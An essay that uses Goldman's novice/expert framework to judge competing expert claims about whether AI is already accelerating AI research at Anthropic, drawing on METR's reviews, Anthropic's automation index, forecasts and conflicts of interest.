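Judging whether Apple's puzzles were a fair test of reasoning requires knowing how reasoning models work. Most voters, investors and ministers don't know this, so they have to decide which experts to believe. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described this as the problem of a novice facing two experts. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust their own opinions enough to use them in choosing between the experts.

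Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, appraisals of their competence, and agreement from other experts. He thinks these can sometimes justify trusting one expert over another, though he calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". A reply to him, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give novices better-justified beliefs.

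The dispute over whether AI is already speeding up AI research is a good test of these five kinds of evidence because few outsiders can examine the facts directly.

### Arguments a novice can't check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if novices can't tell whether it is true. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes an argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that relies on such a statement. Patel says that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 88 hours. He therefore expects AI to suddenly become much better at improving itself. Anyone can follow this argument, but a novice can't tell whether AI research is enough like mathematics for it to hold.

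Novices can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more. For example, METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration it found at Anthropic. The economists Garicano and Imas argue that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. A novice can see that METR's finding doesn't fully answer their argument, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

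A novice may trust the better debater. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching instead of knowledge, and many of the best-known commentators on AI have had years of practice on podcasts and blogs.

### Five experts who count as one

If most experts agree, it seems sensible to side with them. Goldman shows that this depends on how they came to agree. When a second expert agrees with the first, the combined evidence is:

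combined likelihood ratio = first expert's ratio × (chance the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance the second agrees if it is false)

Once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence for it only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If he repeats whatever the first expert believes, he agrees 100% of the time in both cases, and his agreement adds nothing. The same is true if he agrees 80% of the time regardless of the facts. For his agreement to count, he must be someone who would sometimes have caught the first expert's mistake.

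Suppose an expert endorses a claim, and he is three times as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false. Four other experts agree with him. In the middle row of the table, each of the four checks his work separately and agrees 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false.

| How the other four reached their view | Combined ratio | Starting from 50%, a novice should move to |
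|---|---|---|
| Independently, and as reliably as the first | 3⁵ = 243 | 99.6% |
| By checking the first expert's work | 3 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 15 | 94% |
| By repeating the first expert | 3 | 75% |

Two independent doubters, each as reliable as the first expert, would have a combined ratio of 9 against the claim and would outweigh all five people in the bottom row.

After METR published its findings on 5 November, many news sites and bloggers repeated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. They all relied on METR, which relied on Anthropic's data, so a novice should count them as little more than one source. Sceptics share sources too. According to Noahpinion, the writer Theo Jaffee echoed Naam's arguments, and both used OpenAI's figures on how much research its agents can do. Garicano and Imas add more to Naam's case than Jaffee does, because they also looked at spending.

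### Credentials, reviews and track records

Credentials show that established experts think someone has mastered a field's methods and accepted facts, but not that the person is free from bias. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Credentials also do little to settle disputes about AI, because Jordan and LeCun have excellent ones, and so do many of the researchers whose forecasts they reject. Skill at building AI doesn't show that someone can predict its effects.

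Outside reviews of a particular argument are more useful. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. METR argued in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion and that it rested mainly on one of the company's small staff surveys.

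METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A non-expert who can't judge the survey can still learn that reviewers with access to private data twice found Anthropic too confident about what its models couldn't do.

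Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for deciding which expert to trust. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether she was right. AI forecasters can pass a similar test by predicting benchmark scores, though accurate predictions don't prove that a forecaster understands research inside a company.

The sceptical forecasts of the speed-up look too low so far. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put it at 1.5 times or more. METR's estimate of about two times is closest to Anthropic's, but METR used Anthropic's data to make it, so treating it as proof that Anthropic forecasts well would be partly circular.

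Anthropic's employees have a less impressive record. In a November 2025 thread reposted by the LessWrong user wunan, Hjalmar Wijk suspected that they were overestimating how much Claude helped them. The median estimate among heavy users was then a twofold gain. A year later, employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Individual productivity and the pace of progress are different things, but a 12-fold gain in productivity alongside a doubling in the pace of progress suggests that Wijk was right to be wary.

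### Who gains from which answer?

Goldman thinks a novice who knows nothing else about two experts should put more trust in the one who has no reason to mislead than in the one who does. He cites research on economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But companies may also choose to study drugs that they already have good reason to think are worth the money, so funding can predict a conclusion without having distorted anyone's reasoning.

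Experts' interests are hard to use as evidence of bias in the AI debate because one can easily argue that they push in either direction. An AI company gains from describing its models as powerful if it wants investors, and as limited if it wants to avoid regulation. Critics who want a following can also gain from either claim. If a person's interests would explain the opposite claim equally well, we learn very little from them about why he made this one.

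Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that AI is speeding up its research if this is true and, because the claim attracts investors, a 60% chance if it is false. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a novice who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 60% likely. If the company were equally likely to make the announcement either way, she should ignore it. The announcement would count against the claim only if the company were more likely to make it when the claim was false. Self-interest can therefore make testimony worthless, but it doesn't usually make it evidence for the opposite.

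Employees of AI companies can use unreleased models that outsiders can't test, but they also own shares and often expected fast progress before they joined. Showing the same evidence to people the company doesn't pay would help separate these influences.

METR's investigation came close to doing this. From August to October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). If Mowshowitz is right that they had expected little acceleration, access moved them towards the view of Anthropic's employees, which suggests that money isn't the only reason for the employees' optimism.

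METR has interests too, however. Its work matters more if AI is dangerous. It doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, but it depends on AI companies for access, and a company that disliked its conclusions could refuse access next time. METR also worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who gave it data and analysis and commented on its work. Working closely with people can make their views more persuasive, even when nobody is paid.

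Funders with strong views about AI also pay for some of the forecasting research. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2019 Metaculus questions and for the eight-week collaboration between worried forecasters and sceptics. Its staff also recommended many of the participants in the collaboration. A funder can influence research without anyone falsifying an answer, because it helps decide which questions researchers ask and whom they invite. But both projects published results that don't especially favour Open Philanthropy's views. The sceptics' estimates hardly moved during the collaboration, and the forecasters showed no overall bias on the Metaculus questions. Readers therefore have more reason to suspect the choice of questions and participants than the numbers.

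### When is an admission worth believing?

People usually find a statement more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. The extra trust is justified when the speaker probably wouldn't have made the statement if it were false.

Suppose a company that wants to impress investors says its models can't yet do research. If the company would say this 40% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 8. Suppose saying so also helps the company avoid costly safety measures, so it would make the claim 30% of the time when it is false. The ratio then falls to about 1.3. Anthropic's February statement about the limits of Opus 4.6 sounds like an admission that its product isn't very good, but it also supported the company's case that the product was safe.

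Warnings can also serve the interests of those who give them. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, raised the possibility that people could lose control of self-improving AI. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus called it "a bait and switch" because he thought Anthropic had shown only that people could write code faster with AI. A reader commented that the company was really asking for money.

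Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, is harder to dismiss as marketing. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the essay drew an angry response from President Trump. A slowdown could also cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. But if every company slowed down together, those already ahead might keep their lead. The essay is therefore some evidence that Amodei believes his warnings, but an outsider can't judge how strong that evidence is without knowing what he expected to lose by publishing it.

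A small concession can also make readers trust a larger claim. In June Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code, then admitted that this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain. It also reported that models had suggested a better next step than a human researcher in 64% of 129 cases. Tom's Hardware credits the company for its admission about the code but notes that it had picked cases in which the human's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic was honest about the code, but readers still needed to check the other result separately.

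### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That was the share in August, up from below 1% in February. The figure comes from an index that Anthropic published in September, using a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

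Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to evaluate that product. The increase may still be real, but the whole index will be too high if the model consistently overrates AI's role.

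Even an accurate index wouldn't measure speed. Suppose its percentages are shares of working time. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. But suppose the tasks Claude leads go ten times as fast and the 64% on which it collaborates go twice as fast. The total is then:

1 ÷ (0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10) ≈ 2.2 times as fast

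If checking Claude's work takes as long as doing it, there is no gain. The index is consistent with all three results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the pace of progress more directly. It compared growth before and after October 2025 in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives the results of several versions of the analysis. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, so the last column of the table counts only 80% of each increase.

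| METR's analysis | Pace compared with before | Pace with AI's share alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result | 1.1 times | about 1.1 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | about 1.3 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | about 1.7 times |
| Highest result | 2.9 times | about 2.5 times |

The last column is only a rough guide, because METR is very unsure of the 80%, and the share might differ if the true acceleration is smaller. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

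In September, Naam argued from public data that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. The case for a lasting acceleration is stronger if Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam and METR could therefore both have reasoned well from the evidence they had seen.

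They were also partly answering different questions. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself. He denies that this will make progress run away, because he calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simplified model, this means that each improvement in AI leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. At a fifth, one unit of progress eventually becomes:

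1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 units

AI could therefore speed up research without causing an explosion. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, which counts against Naam's view. But METR changed its mind about several bottlenecks during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Naam also writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

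In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This may be true, but it is also convenient for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

An outsider can reasonably conclude that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, at least on well-specified tasks. The best reason is that METR's investigators, who had expected a smaller effect, reached this view after seeing the internal data. A doubling is plausible, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from one company. Neither the index nor METR's estimate shows that runaway progress will follow.

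Outsiders will be able to check some of this when Anthropic releases its newer models. If independent testers find that scores have risen no faster than they did before October 2025, METR's main estimate was probably too high. Figures from other companies would help too. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the trend in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, in late November and asked other companies to do the same. OpenAI chose this measure itself, but outsiders could use it to compare companies if they all reported it the same way.

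These figures would show how fast AI is improving, not how much of the improvement is due to AI. To measure that, a company could run a randomised trial on its own researchers. Many developers in METR's second trial didn't want to work without AI, but researchers might agree to use last year's model on a random half of their tasks.
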